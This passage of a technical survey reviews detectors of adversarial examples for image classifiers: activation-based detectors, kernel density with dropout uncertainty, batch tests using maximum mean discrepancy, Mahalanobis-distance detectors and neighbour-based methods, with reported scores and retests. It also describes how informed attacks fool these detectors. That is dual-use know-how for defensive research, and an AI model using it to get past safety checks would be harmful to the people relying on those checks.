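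Changing an attack's norm can reduce a detector's performance more than changing its algorithm. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, trained a second copy of a classifier to check the first one's predictions, using only L∞ examples from projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was about 79% against three informed L∞ attacks, projected gradient descent and two it had not seen. Against an L2 attack, the AUC fell to 65%, and the checker caught fewer than 3% of adversarial images at a threshold that flagged about 5% of clean ones. Part of the drop may come from the L2 attack's larger budget, since it could move an image by an L2 distance of 3.0, while an L∞ change of 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.74.

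### Coarser summaries of the activations

A detector trained on raw activations can rely on patterns specific to one attack, so some researchers reduced the activations to simpler quantities before training.

*Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (Li and Li, 2016) starts by applying principal component analysis to one layer of a VGG network, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs and 4,000 adversarial examples. This analysis finds the directions in which data varies and ranks them from most to least variation. The adversarial examples looked ordinary in the two leading directions, but some lay 5 or 10 standard deviations from the mean in directions where clean images barely vary.

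A classifier trained on those minor directions separated adversarial examples from normal ones with more than 99% accuracy. Li and Li abandoned it because the minor directions contribute almost nothing to the network's prediction, so an attacker who knew of the detector could make the activations look normal along those directions and still get the wrong class.

Their final design treats the output of a convolutional layer as a sample of points, one for each position in the image. It records the minimum, maximum and quartiles of each filter over all positions, and how far the points typically lie from the average along each principal component. These statistics go to a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary.

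Each convolutional layer has its own classifier, and together they form a cascade. The first classifier accepts images that look clearly clean and passes the rest to the second, which also uses the second layer's statistics. The cascade flags an image only if no stage accepts it as clean. On the network AlexNet, Li and Li set each stage to pass on 97% of the adversarial examples it receives, so five stages would catch about 86% (0.97⁵). If each stage also accepted half of the clean images it received, the cascade would wrongly flag only about 3% of clean images.

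The adversarial examples came from the optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues, known as L-BFGS. The cascade reached 83.4% accuracy and an AUC of 90.7% on AlexNet, and 90.7% accuracy on VGG-16. The best single layers had reached 79% and 84%.

Li and Li also tested the AlexNet cascade on images that a genetic algorithm had evolved until the network classified them confidently. Accuracy was 97.3%, although the training set contained no such images. This is weak evidence of transfer between attacks, because the evolved images are out-of-distribution inputs that don't resemble photographs. Li and Li attribute the result to the images' unnatural statistics.

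In *SafetyNet*, Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth simplified the activations further by replacing each activation in a late ReLU layer with a code that records only which thresholds it exceeds. With a single threshold of 0.5, the activations (0, 2.1, 0.3, 4.0) become 0101, and so do (0.2, 0.9, 0, 7.5). An attack that changes the activations without moving any of them across a threshold does not change the code. They assumed that adversarial examples activate unfamiliar combinations of late neurons.

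A support vector machine then compares the new code c with stored codes cᵢ from clean and adversarial training examples:

f(c) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ exp(−‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2σ²) + b.

Here yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the type of example, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant b. For binary codes, ‖c − cᵢ‖² is the number of neurons on which the two codes differ. With σ = 1, only close matches contribute much. A stored code that differs in three places contributes exp(−1.5), or 22% of its full weight, and one that differs in ten contributes less than 1%.

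SafetyNet did about as well on CIFAR-10 as the detector of Metzen and colleagues when both were tested on the same attacks they were trained on. When both were trained on an L∞ attack and tested on other attacks, SafetyNet lost less accuracy. Lu and colleagues think that the coarse codes leave out details that would otherwise interfere with detection.

DeepFool was harder to detect on ImageNet, where it can choose among 1,000 classes, some very similar to the correct one. It became easier to detect when it had to push the correct class out of the network's top five guesses. Lu and colleagues also used SafetyNet in a system that checks whether a photograph matches its depth map. One version flagged 81% to 89% of adversarial inputs, but also 12% to 17% of clean ones. They report that informed attacks mostly failed.

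Another way to avoid relying on one layer is to train a detector on each. *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) attached a detector to every hidden layer and combined their outputs. Average accuracy across four attacks was 92.7% on one dataset and 90.5% on another.

### Retests with a stronger attack

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector of Metzen and colleagues on the same kind of network and attached it at the same early position. It caught 99% of the examples made with the fast gradient method or JSMA. They then tested against their own optimisation attack, with an attacker who did not know about the detector. The best detector they could train had a true positive rate of 81% and a false positive rate of 28%, or 76.5% accuracy on a test set that is half clean and half adversarial.

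Carlini and Wagner found the detector very hard to train, despite trying different optimisers and settings, so a better training procedure might have improved its results somewhat. Using the inner layer did seem to help, since detectors that used only the pixels of CIFAR-10 images needed a false positive rate of 40% to detect 70% of the adversarial examples from the same attack.

Li and Li's method did worse. Carlini and Wagner trained its first stage on examples from the optimisation attack, so the result can't be due to an unfamiliar attack. On MNIST, the true positive rate was 62% at a false positive rate of 37%. On CIFAR-10, it was 56% at a false positive rate of 40%, compared with the 40% true positive rate that flagging 40% of all inputs at random would give.

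They also report false positive rates of 92% and 98% for the whole cascade. Those figures deserve less weight because their cascade rejects an image as soon as one stage flags it. Li and Li's cascade rejects an image only if every stage flags it, so each added stage lowers the number of false alarms. The first-stage figures don't depend on this difference and are poor enough to undermine the method on these two datasets. Li and Li had tested it only on ImageNet.

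### Graphs of activations

In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier detectors analyze layers in isolation and don't capture how signals pass between them. NeuroTrace turns each classification into a graph. Each node represents a feature map or neuron and stores summary statistics such as its average activation and share of zeros. Edges represent the connections between layers and have the network's weights. The graph includes only nodes with sufficiently strong activations, so different inputs can produce different graphs.

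A second network, a graph neural network, then classifies the graph as clean or adversarial. It repeatedly updates each node by mixing in its neighbours' values, then averages over all the nodes. On CIFAR-10, each graph has about 2,300 nodes and 109,000 edges.

When the training and test examples came from the same attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 96.8% to 99.0% across six attacks. Accuracy was between 96.7% and 100% in a harder test, where the detector was trained on attacks that use the classifier's gradients and tested on attacks that only query its outputs, or the reverse.

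NeuroTrace's experiments were small and allowed large perturbations. Each test on a single attack used 200 clean and 200 adversarial graphs. The percentages in the transfer test are consistent with only about 30 of each, so an accuracy of 98.3% may mean a single mistake. The L∞ budget went up to 0.3, almost ten times the usual 8/255, and Metzen and colleagues had found that larger perturbations are easier to detect. NeuroTrace's high scores therefore don't show that it would detect the small perturbations that earlier detectors struggled with.

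Ben Hmida and colleagues measured extraction times of 16 to 21 seconds per graph for CIFAR-10, although another part of their paper gives 15 to 25 milliseconds. They recommend the method mainly for offline uses such as investigating incidents. They did not try informed attacks, which they call a crucial next step.

Each of these detectors depends on one particular classifier. If a new network replaces that classifier, its activations have different coordinates, and the old detector no longer matches them. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tried to transfer the detector to the new network. Its detector averages each feature map at four depths and converts the results into four nodes of 128 numbers each. The similarity between two nodes determines the strength of the edge between them, and a small graph network produces the score.

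To move the detector, they freeze the graph network and train new conversions from the new classifier's activations. A further network R then corrects each node v, using the old classifier's node u for the same image:

v′ = v + 0.1·tanh(R(v, u)).

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the correction changes each coordinate by at most 0.1. The old classifier has to run alongside the new one to supply u, which adds computation to every prediction.

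Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, another ten-class image collection. Every final test used informed attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The adapted detector had an average AUC of 87.7%, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained from scratch on the new network. Without adaptation, the old detector's AUC was 29.9%, so it usually rated adversarial inputs as less suspicious than clean ones.

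The gain was largest when the new classifier belonged to a different family of networks (85.0% against 78.1%). With only 1% of the new training data, starting from scratch was better on average (78.9% against 76.4%).

These scores are high for detectors under informed attack, especially since the adversarial examples used to train them were aimed only at the classifier. Every attack weighted fooling the classifier and fooling the detector equally, so an attacker who tuned that balance might do better. In *Learning to Verify*, published a month later, the same two researchers directly attacked a simple logistic classifier trained on activations, and its AUC on CIFAR-10 fell to 3%.

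## Kernel density in the last hidden layer

The detectors described so far all learned from adversarial examples that the defender had made in advance. Feinman and colleagues proposed a score that needs only clean training images. It estimates how densely the training images of the predicted class surround an input in the last hidden layer. A low density suggests that the input is adversarial.

### The density score

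Write φ(x) for the activations of the last hidden layer and t for the predicted class. The score is

K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²),

where the sum runs over the training images xᵢ of class t. Each training image adds a bump, which is worth 1 if its activations match those of x exactly and less as the distance grows. The bandwidth σ sets the width of the bump. At a distance of σ an image contributes 0.37, and at 2σ only 0.02. Some papers divide the sum by the number of images in the class, which matters only if the classes differ in size.

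Suppose σ is 0.26 and three training images of the predicted class lie at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with all others too far away to matter. The three contribute 0.55, 0.26 and 0.09, so the score is about 0.91. Doubling all three distances cuts the score by a factor of nine, to about 0.10, and nearly all of that comes from the nearest image.

Feinman and colleagues expected simpler surfaces in the last hidden layer, which also has a manageable number of dimensions. They sum only over training images from the predicted class, because a detector doesn't know the true class. An adversarial example that has only just left its original class may still be near many of that class's training images, and it would look ordinary if the sum included them. Without them, the score measures whether the input resembles the class that the network gave it.

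Feinman and colleagues followed a few MNIST digits through an attack with the basic iterative method. At each step they computed the digit's density among training images of the true class and among those of the class in which the attack ended. Density for the true class fell while density for the wrong class rose, and the curves usually crossed near the step at which the prediction changed. They expected this, since they think an adversarial example moves towards the wrong class's surface but not onto it. The detector works only if the attack stops short of that surface, because a density threshold can't flag an adversarial example whose density for the wrong class is as high as a clean image's.

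### Choosing the bandwidth

If σ is too small, each training image gets its own narrow peak, and clean test images fall into the gaps between peaks. With σ = 0.05, the closer input in the example would score about one ten-millionth instead of 0.91. Feinman and colleagues compare logarithms of the score, which keeps such tiny numbers usable. But with a very small σ, the logarithm depends almost entirely on the distance to the nearest training image, so one stray training image can make an adversarial example look normal.

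If σ is too large, the scores become nearly equal. With σ = 2, the two inputs in the example would score 2.93 and 2.73. The score then only ranks inputs by their distance from the class's average activations, so it misses any empty regions inside the class.

Feinman and colleagues suggest choosing the bandwidth σ under which the training data is most probable. A larger training set allows a smaller σ because it leaves fewer gaps. Ma and colleagues instead chose the σ that gave the highest AUC across their attacks, which requires adversarial examples. Their best values were 3.79 for MNIST, 1.0 for SVHN and 0.26 for CIFAR-10. They found that the density score's AUC was quite sensitive to σ, so a defender can't simply copy a bandwidth from another network.

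### Disagreement under dropout

For adversarial examples near the decision boundary, which density can miss, Feinman and colleagues added a measure of the network's uncertainty. It uses dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step. Normally every neuron is active once training is over. Feinman and colleagues keep switching neurons off, run the same input through the network T = 50 times, and measure how much the outputs vary:

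U(x) = (1/T) Σᵢ ‖yᵢ‖² − ‖(1/T) Σᵢ yᵢ‖²,

where yᵢ is the list of class probabilities from run i. With two classes and two runs, U is 0 if both runs give (0.9, 0.1). If one run gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), U is 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32.

Losing a few neurons can change the prediction for an input close to a decision boundary, but usually not for one far past it. On CIFAR-10, 83.4% of BIM-A examples, which lie just over the boundary, had a higher U than the images they came from. Only 4.0% of BIM-B examples, which lie well past it, had a higher U, so by this measure the network was usually more certain of the wrong answer than it had been of the right one. Ma and colleagues suggest that these examples lie so deep in the wrong class that the network gives the same answer even with half of the activations missing.

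A detector can still use U to detect BIM-B if it is trained on BIM-B examples. Ma and colleagues' detector, trained this way, reached an AUC of 97.3% on CIFAR-10, presumably by treating unusually low uncertainty as a sign of an attack. When they trained it on the fast gradient method instead, its AUC on BIM-B was 2.65%, so it scored nearly all of these attacks as less likely to be adversarial than clean images.

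Density did much better on the same attack, BIM-B. It was lower for the adversarial example than for the original image in 98.8% of cases, compared with 76.4% for BIM-A. One possible reason is that BIM-B pushes the activations beyond those of the wrong class's training images, into a region where the network is very confident but clean data is rare.

### First results

Feinman and colleagues combined the two scores by logistic regression, fitting a weight to each on adversarial examples from every attack in the test. This gave the combined detector an advantage over a plain density threshold, which needs no adversarial examples. The negative examples included noisy images. The combination did better than either score alone, with an AUC over all attacks together of 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN.

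On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 95.4% against BIM-B and 92.2% against Carlini and Wagner's attack, but only 72.2% against the fast gradient method, the simplest attack in the set. About 30% of the fast gradient examples had a higher density than their originals, although this attack made some of the largest changes to the images. Adversarial examples therefore did not reliably fall in sparse regions, even in the experiments that introduced the score.

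### Conflicting results on CIFAR-10

Carlini and Wagner confirmed that density detects their attack on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they searched for the closest adversarial example to each test image and compared the densities of the two. The adversarial example had the higher density in 80% of cases, meaning that its activations were more typical of the wrong class than the original's were of the right one. Feinman and colleagues had instead found a lower density for 92.4% of adversarial examples from a version of the same attack.

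Later experiments gave mixed results. Ma and colleagues obtained an AUC of 91.4% for density alone against this attack. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports 95.3%. But in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), a detector that combined density with the largest softmax probability reached only 55.9% on one network and 58.7% on another.

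| Source | Network and clean accuracy | Average L2 change | Result for density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | 12 layers, 82.6% | 2.70 | Lower than the original for 92.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner | Residual network, 91.5% | 0.169 | Higher than the original for 80% |
| Ma and colleagues | 12 layers, 84.6% | 0.37 | AUC 91.4% |
| *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* | 32-layer residual network, 92.9% | – | AUC 95.3% |
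| *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* | 34-layer residual network | – | AUC 55.9%, with softmax confidence |

The AUC compares an adversarial example with a random clean image, while Carlini and Wagner compared each adversarial example with its own original. Clean images vary considerably in density, so most adversarial examples could be slightly denser than their originals and the AUC could still be near 50%, but not near 95%. If 80% of the adversarial examples are denser than their originals, the AUC against those originals can't exceed 68%, even if all the increases occur among the images with the lowest density. Carlini and Wagner's result is therefore compatible with the poor AUC in the 2018 paper but not with the two good ones.

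The attacks also differed. Feinman and colleagues used the L0 version, which changes few pixels but may change them a lot. Its average L2 change was sixteen times that of the L2 version Carlini and Wagner used. This difference in size could explain much of the disagreement between the two groups, but it doesn't explain Ma and colleagues' result, since their changes averaged only 0.37. In their experiments, size also predicted detectability poorly. BIM-A made larger changes, averaging 0.48, but density's AUC against it was only 68.4%.

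The type of network does not seem to explain the difference in results. Feinman and colleagues and Ma and colleagues used plain convolutional networks with accuracies below 85%, while Carlini and Wagner used a more accurate residual network. But the AUC of 95.3% also comes from a residual network, slightly more accurate than Carlini and Wagner's.

Kernel density is also worse at detecting high-confidence adversarial examples. In *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, its AUC fell from 95.3% to 75.4% when the attack's confidence setting, κ, was set to 10, which makes the network very sure of the wrong class. This makes sense, since an example deeper inside the wrong class would have more neighbours there. Carlini and Wagner's 80% is more surprising because they were looking for the closest adversarial example, which should be only just past the boundary.

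A badly chosen bandwidth σ could also have spoiled Carlini and Wagner's test, but they don't report the value they used. The value in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* was about 1.96, more than seven times Ma and colleagues' 0.26, although the two are hard to compare because activations differ in scale between networks. A bad bandwidth is a less likely explanation for the AUC of 55.9%, because the settings in that experiment were tuned by cross-validation.

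The formula printed in Carlini and Wagner's paper is missing the minus sign in the exponent. If their code had the same error, "higher density" would mean farther from the training data, and the 80% figure would be consistent with the good results. But the detector would then have failed on MNIST, where they found that it worked.

No difference in the published set-ups explains all five results. The safest reading is that density in the last hidden layer sometimes detects this attack on CIFAR-10 and sometimes barely beats guessing, so a defender has to measure it on the network in question. Carlini and Wagner's results for the companion dropout score are also hard to explain. The score caught 95% of their attack's examples on CIFAR-10, where density had failed, but only 75% on MNIST, where density had worked.

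### Training the network to suit the score

A defender can make density more informative by retraining the classifier. Ordinary training pushes the true class's probability towards 1 but does little to control how the other classes share the rest. The method in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, called reverse cross-entropy, first trains the network to give the true class the lowest probability. With ten classes, the target is 0 for the true class and 1/9 for each of the others. Changing the sign of every logit then makes the least likely class the most likely, which gives a normal classifier.

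This training makes the nine wrong classes about equally unlikely for a clean image, which confines the activations of each class to a narrow region around a low-dimensional surface. To have a normal density, an adversarial example now has to land inside that region as well as cross the decision boundary.

On CIFAR-10, density's AUC rose from 95.3% to 98.2% against Carlini and Wagner's attack and from 75.4% to 91.8% against its high-confidence version. It fell slightly, from 99.7% to 98.0%, against the fast gradient method. The classifier's error rate on clean images hardly changed, going from 7.1% to 7.0%. However, the defender can no longer add the detector to an already trained network.

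### Testing whole batches

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) set an easier task, in which the defender has one batch of inputs known to be clean and must decide whether a second batch is all clean or all adversarial. They argued that adversarial and natural inputs must have different distributions, because otherwise a network that classifies natural inputs well would also classify adversarial ones well. This argument doesn't establish how many inputs a test would need to detect the difference.

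Their test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a kernel k that measures the similarity of two inputs, its square is

MMD² = avg k(x, x′) + avg k(y, y′) − 2 avg k(x, y),

where x and x′ come from one batch and y and y′ from the other. With a Gaussian kernel, k is the same bump as in the density score. If both batches come from the same distribution, inputs are about as similar across batches as within them, and the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.6 within one batch, 0.7 within the other and 0.5 across the two, MMD² is 0.3.

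To judge whether an MMD value is large, the defender pools the two batches, shuffles them into two new ones and computes the MMD again. Repeating this many times shows how large the MMD tends to be by chance. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the defender concludes that the batches come from different distributions.

Grosse and colleagues applied the test to raw inputs, such as pixels, and counted an attack as confidently detected only if all 200 repetitions of the test detected it. On MNIST, this required batches of 50 inputs for the fast gradient method and 100 for JSMA. An attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel per image went undetected even with batches of 500. The test also can't identify which inputs in a batch are adversarial, because a single input provides almost no information about the distribution it came from.

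Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their own attack. The test failed on MNIST with batches of 100, and on CIFAR-10 even with all 10,000 test images. They concluded that statistical tests would need significant changes to detect adversarial examples.

Gao, Liu and colleagues proposed such changes in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020). They reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10 with six attacks and traced it to three causes. First, a Gaussian kernel on pixels compares images poorly because it gives no extra weight to the places where clean and adversarial images differ. Second, earlier users had not tuned the kernel's bandwidth. Third, shuffling assumes that the inputs are independent, but an attacker may make several adversarial images from one photograph, which can cause too many false alarms. By one measure, dependence in such batches was 1% to 14%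 stronger than in clean data.

Gao and colleagues therefore compare images mainly by their activations in the layer just before the logits, the same layer where Feinman and colleagues computed density. Of five layers in one network, this one showed the clearest difference between clean and adversarial images. Gao and colleagues tune the kernel on part of the suspect batch, choosing the settings that best separate that part from clean data, and run the test on the rest. They replace the shuffling with a resampling method designed for dependent data.

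With batches of 500 and an L∞ budget of 8/255, the new test detected each of the six attacks more often than any rival test did, while its false alarm rate stayed close to the intended 5%. It also worked when the activations came from a different network than the one under attack. A version with the same activations but a fixed kernel helped confirm that much of the gain came from the activations. Carlini and Wagner's negative result therefore came from using pixels and an untuned kernel, and is not evidence that the two distributions are the same.

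Tuning on the suspect batch also makes the test harder to attack, because an attacker can't know the final kernel when submitting the images. Gao and colleagues attacked a version of the test with fixed settings, using images designed to fool both the test and the classifier. Only 61% of these images fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for the ordinary attack, and the test still detected the batch.

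A batch test can detect adversarial examples even when a detector for single inputs is nearly useless. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and adversarial examples shift its centre by a fifth of a standard deviation. The AUC for single inputs is then about 56%, close to the worst result for density on CIFAR-10. But the averages of two batches of 500, one clean and one adversarial, would differ by about 3.2 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. Gao and colleagues suggest that a buyer of labelled images could use the test to check whether a supplier has mixed in adversarial ones. The test doesn't suit a system that has to accept or reject each image as it arrives.

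## Class-wise Gaussians and neighbour distances across layers

Kernel density treats a step of a given length the same in every direction of activation space. But clean activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a step that is ordinary in one direction may be very rare in another. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by measuring each step relative to the data's spread in that direction. Lee and colleagues built a detector on this distance in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, and several later papers compare their own detectors with Lee's.

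### Distance in units of spread

Suppose the activations of a class vary independently in two directions, with variances of 4 and 0.01. The squared Mahalanobis distance divides the square of each step by the variance in its direction. A step of length 1 in the first direction scores 1/4 = 0.25, and a step of length 0.5 in the second scores 0.25/0.01 = 25. The shorter step scores a hundred times as much because it covers five standard deviations rather than half of one.

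Lee and colleagues apply this idea to several layers of a finished classifier. They first average each feature map over all its positions, which leaves one number per map. From clean training images they then compute the mean activations μ_c of each class c, and a single covariance matrix Σ that describes how activations vary around the mean of their own class. All classes share this matrix. If h(x) is the list of activations for an input x, its squared distance from the nearest class is

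D(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

In the example, Σ has 4 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A large D(x) suggests that the input is adversarial or out-of-distribution. The nearest class may not be the one the network predicts.

The argument for this score starts from the last hidden layer. Suppose that the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, and that all classes have the same covariance. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the density of class c at the point h is

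−½ hᵀΣ⁻¹h + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in comparisons between classes. The remaining terms are a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, which is the form of a logit. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance therefore lead to a softmax classifier.

A softmax classifier can also work well on activations with other distributions, so its success doesn't show that the activations are Gaussian. Lee and colleagues conclude only that they might be. As evidence, they report that assigning each test image to the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the network's own predictions.

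### Adjusting the input and combining layers

Before the final measurement, the detector moves the input slightly closer to its nearest class:

x̂ = x − η · sign(∇ₓD(x)).

This adjustment resembles a step of the fast gradient method, except that it reduces the Mahalanobis distance instead of raising the network's error. The detector then uses D(x̂) as the score. The adjustment helps if it reduces the distance more for clean inputs than for abnormal ones.

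Lee and colleagues measured how the adjustment affects the detection of out-of-distribution images, using SVHN images and a residual network trained on CIFAR-10. The adjustment raised the AUC from 93.9% to 98.3%. Combining several layers without the adjustment gave 98.4%, and doing both gave 99.1%.

The detector combines layers by taking a weighted sum of their scores. Logistic regression fits the weights that best separate clean from abnormal examples, and layers that don't help get weights near zero. Estimating the class means and the covariance requires only clean images, but choosing the weights and the step size η also requires abnormal examples.

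### Known and unknown attacks

Tuning requires adversarial examples, so Lee and colleagues tested two versions of each detector, one tuned on the attack used in the test and the other tuned only on the fast gradient method. They used 10% of the test images for tuning and the rest for evaluation. The table gives the AUC of both versions, starting with the one tuned on the test attack. CIFAR-100 is a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, and DenseNet is a network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers.

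| Network and dataset | Basic iterative method | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network, CIFAR-10 | 99.6% / 98.9% | 91.6% / 78.1% | 95.8% / 93.9% |
| Residual network, CIFAR-100 | 96.9% / 96.4% | 85.3% / 82.0% | 91.8% / 91.0% |
| Residual network, SVHN | 97.2% / 95.4% | 95.7% / 72.2% | 92.2% / 86.7% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.8% / 99.5% | 83.4% / 83.4% | 87.3% / 88.0% |

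The detector's AUC usually fell only slightly on unfamiliar attacks, but against DeepFool it fell by more than 13 points on one network and more than 23 on another. A defender who tunes the detector on the fast gradient method therefore can't assume it will work as well against attacks that make very small changes. The second version also doesn't test a detector that has never seen an adversarial example, because it still learned its weights from one attack.

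Lee and colleagues compared their Mahalanobis detector with local intrinsic dimension (LID), a score that estimates the dimension of the data around a point from the distances to its neighbours. The Mahalanobis detector had the higher AUC in every comparison except DeepFool on the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, where it scored 83.4% and LID scored 85.1%. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack on the residual network for CIFAR-10, LID reached 82.2% when tuned on that attack, compared with 95.8% for the Mahalanobis detector.

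### Why the narrow directions matter

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, accept these results but reject the explanation because they consider a shared covariance implausible. A softmax classifier compares activations with each class's weights largely by angle, so each class tends to spread outward from the origin in its own direction, and no single covariance matrix can describe them all well.

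Another possible explanation comes from the formula. Ten class means span at most nine dimensions, so in a layer with 512 activations, the differences between an input's ten distances depend on at most nine combinations of those activations. Variation in the other directions adds the same amount to all ten distances, so it can't affect which class is nearest, but it still counts towards D(x).

Kamoi and Kobayashi's measurements on a CIFAR-10 residual network fit this explanation. They used principal component analysis to rank the 512 directions of the last hidden layer by variance, then trained a simple classifier on different subsets. The classifier was 94.1% accurate with the nine highest-variance directions, the same as with all 512, but 20.5% accurate with the other 503, where guessing would give 10%.

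For detection, the pattern was reversed. The full Mahalanobis distance separated SVHN images from CIFAR-10 images with an AUC of 93.9%. The 503 narrow directions alone gave 94.1%, while the nine wide ones gave 88.1%. Ordinary distance from the mean, which the wide directions dominate, gave 89.3%. Adversarial examples from the fast gradient method also varied more than clean images along the narrow directions.

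Many small deviations can add up to a clear signal. If the activations were Gaussian, the squared distance of clean inputs from their class mean would average 512, with a standard deviation of 32. The step that scored 25 in the example would be too small to distinguish from this variation. But if adversarial examples had 20% more variance than clean images in each of 500 narrow directions, their average score would rise by 100, or about three standard deviations.

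Kamoi and Kobayashi then removed the classes, fitting one mean and one covariance to all the training images and measuring the distance from that mean. On the CIFAR-10 residual network, this simpler score reached an AUC of 95.8% against Carlini and Wagner's attack, compared with 95.9% for their rerun of the original method. With tuning on the fast gradient method alone, it did better than the original against DeepFool (86.2% compared with 80.6%).

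Class information did matter in one case. Without it, the AUC for detecting DeepFool on the CIFAR-100 residual network fell from 85.3% to 73.5%. On a DenseNet for the same dataset, the AUC barely changed. In most of these experiments, then, the detector only needed to measure how far an input strays in directions where clean data varies little, and could do so without class-wise Gaussians.

Lee and colleagues' results are also evidence against their explanation. The link between Gaussians and softmax applies only to the last hidden layer, but earlier layers often gave better scores, including against DeepFool.

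Kamoi and Kobayashi describe the Mahalanobis score as a powerful variant of detection by minor principal components, which Li and Li had tried first. Li and Li abandoned those components because an informed attacker could make them look normal, and such an attacker could do the same to the Mahalanobis score.

### A covariance for each class

If a shared covariance is unrealistic, each class can be given its own. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, with a detector that they also apply to machine-written text and false statements by language models. They write each class's covariance as the entrywise product of a matrix common to all classes and a matrix specific to that class.

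The fitting method also protects against bad training data. One version fits the mean and covariance to the most compact part of each class and ignores the remaining images. Another ignores individual activations that look corrupted. Both versions use only clean data, but the final classifier, which turns the distance into a decision, trains on both clean and adversarial examples.

Zhang and colleagues compared their detector with LID and with Lee and colleagues' detector, mainly on residual networks and DenseNets. Their detector matched or beat both in the simpler settings, such as fast gradient and basic iterative attacks on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it did worse than Lee and colleagues' detector against DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their covariance estimates become unstable when there are many classes and dimensions.

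This is plausible because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. A covariance matrix of 512 activations estimated from one class would have zero variance in some directions, and the detector can't divide by zero. A matrix shared by all classes can be estimated from all 50,000 images. Zhang and colleagues instead reduce the number of dimensions by projecting the activations onto random directions, but this can mix low-variance directions with high-variance ones and so weaken the signal that Kamoi and Kobayashi found. A shared covariance may therefore detect more attacks than separate class covariances, even though it is less realistic, because the defender can estimate it more accurately.

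### Rebuilding the activations

A defender can look for the same kind of deviation with an autoencoder instead of a Gaussian model. The defender trains the autoencoder to compress and reconstruct one layer's activations on clean images, then uses the reconstruction error as the score. Training requires no adversarial examples.

The simplest autoencoder, which uses only weighted sums, reconstructs inputs best when it keeps the directions of greatest variance and discards the rest. Its error is then the input's squared distance from the mean along the discarded directions. In the example with variances of 4 and 0.01, an autoencoder that keeps only the wide direction reconstructs the step of length 1 perfectly. The step of 0.5 along the narrow direction leaves an error of 0.25, compared with an average of 0.01 for clean inputs.

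This score is close to a Mahalanobis distance restricted to the discarded low-variance directions, but it doesn't divide by each direction's variance, so the ones with the most variance dominate it. An autoencoder with nonlinear layers can also fit a curved surface, which a single mean and covariance can't describe.

### Agreement among neighbours

Neighbour methods find the training images whose activations are closest to those of the input and check which classes these images belong to. They make no assumption about the shape of a class. If an attacker alters a photograph of a dog so that the network classifies it as a cat, the photograph's activations should be close to those of dogs in the early layers and to those of cats in the last ones.

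Papernot and McDaniel's *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) pools the neighbours from several inner layers into one list and gives the prediction low confidence if the list mixes classes. The method learns only from clean images. But pooling discards the order of the layers, so a disagreement in the first layer counts as much as one near the end.

Katzir and Elovici (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces*, take the order of the layers into account. They reduce each layer's activations to at most 100 principal components and classify the input at that layer by a vote of its five nearest training images. This gives each input a sequence of labels, one per layer. From clean images they estimate Pᵢ, the probability that the label changes between layer i − 1 and layer i. The likelihood of a new sequence is the product, over these layer transitions,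 of Pᵢ where the label changes and 1 − Pᵢ where it stays the same.

For clean images, the label often changes in early layers but seldom in late ones. Suppose the probability of a change, P, is 0.3 at an early step and 0.01 at a late one. A sequence that changes only at the early step then has a likelihood of 0.3 × 0.99, or about 0.30, compared with 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 for one that changes only at the late step. If an attacked image still gets its original label in the early layers, the label has to change in a late layer, which makes the sequence improbable.

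Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the AUC was 91% on MNIST and 92% on CIFAR-10. Katzir and Elovici used adversarial examples only to choose a threshold, which does not affect the AUC. On CIFAR-10, between 30% and 40% of the false alarms were clean images that the network had misclassified, although it misclassified only 6.3% of clean images. Without those images, the AUC rose to 95%. The detector is partly responding to inputs that the network tends to misclassify, which may be useful in practice but makes its alarms weaker evidence of an attack.

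Katzir and Elovici also hoped that neighbour votes would hinder attackers, because a vote has no gradient to follow. A later attack by Raghuram and colleagues replaces the neighbour counts with a smooth approximation, which has a gradient.

### A joint test over layers

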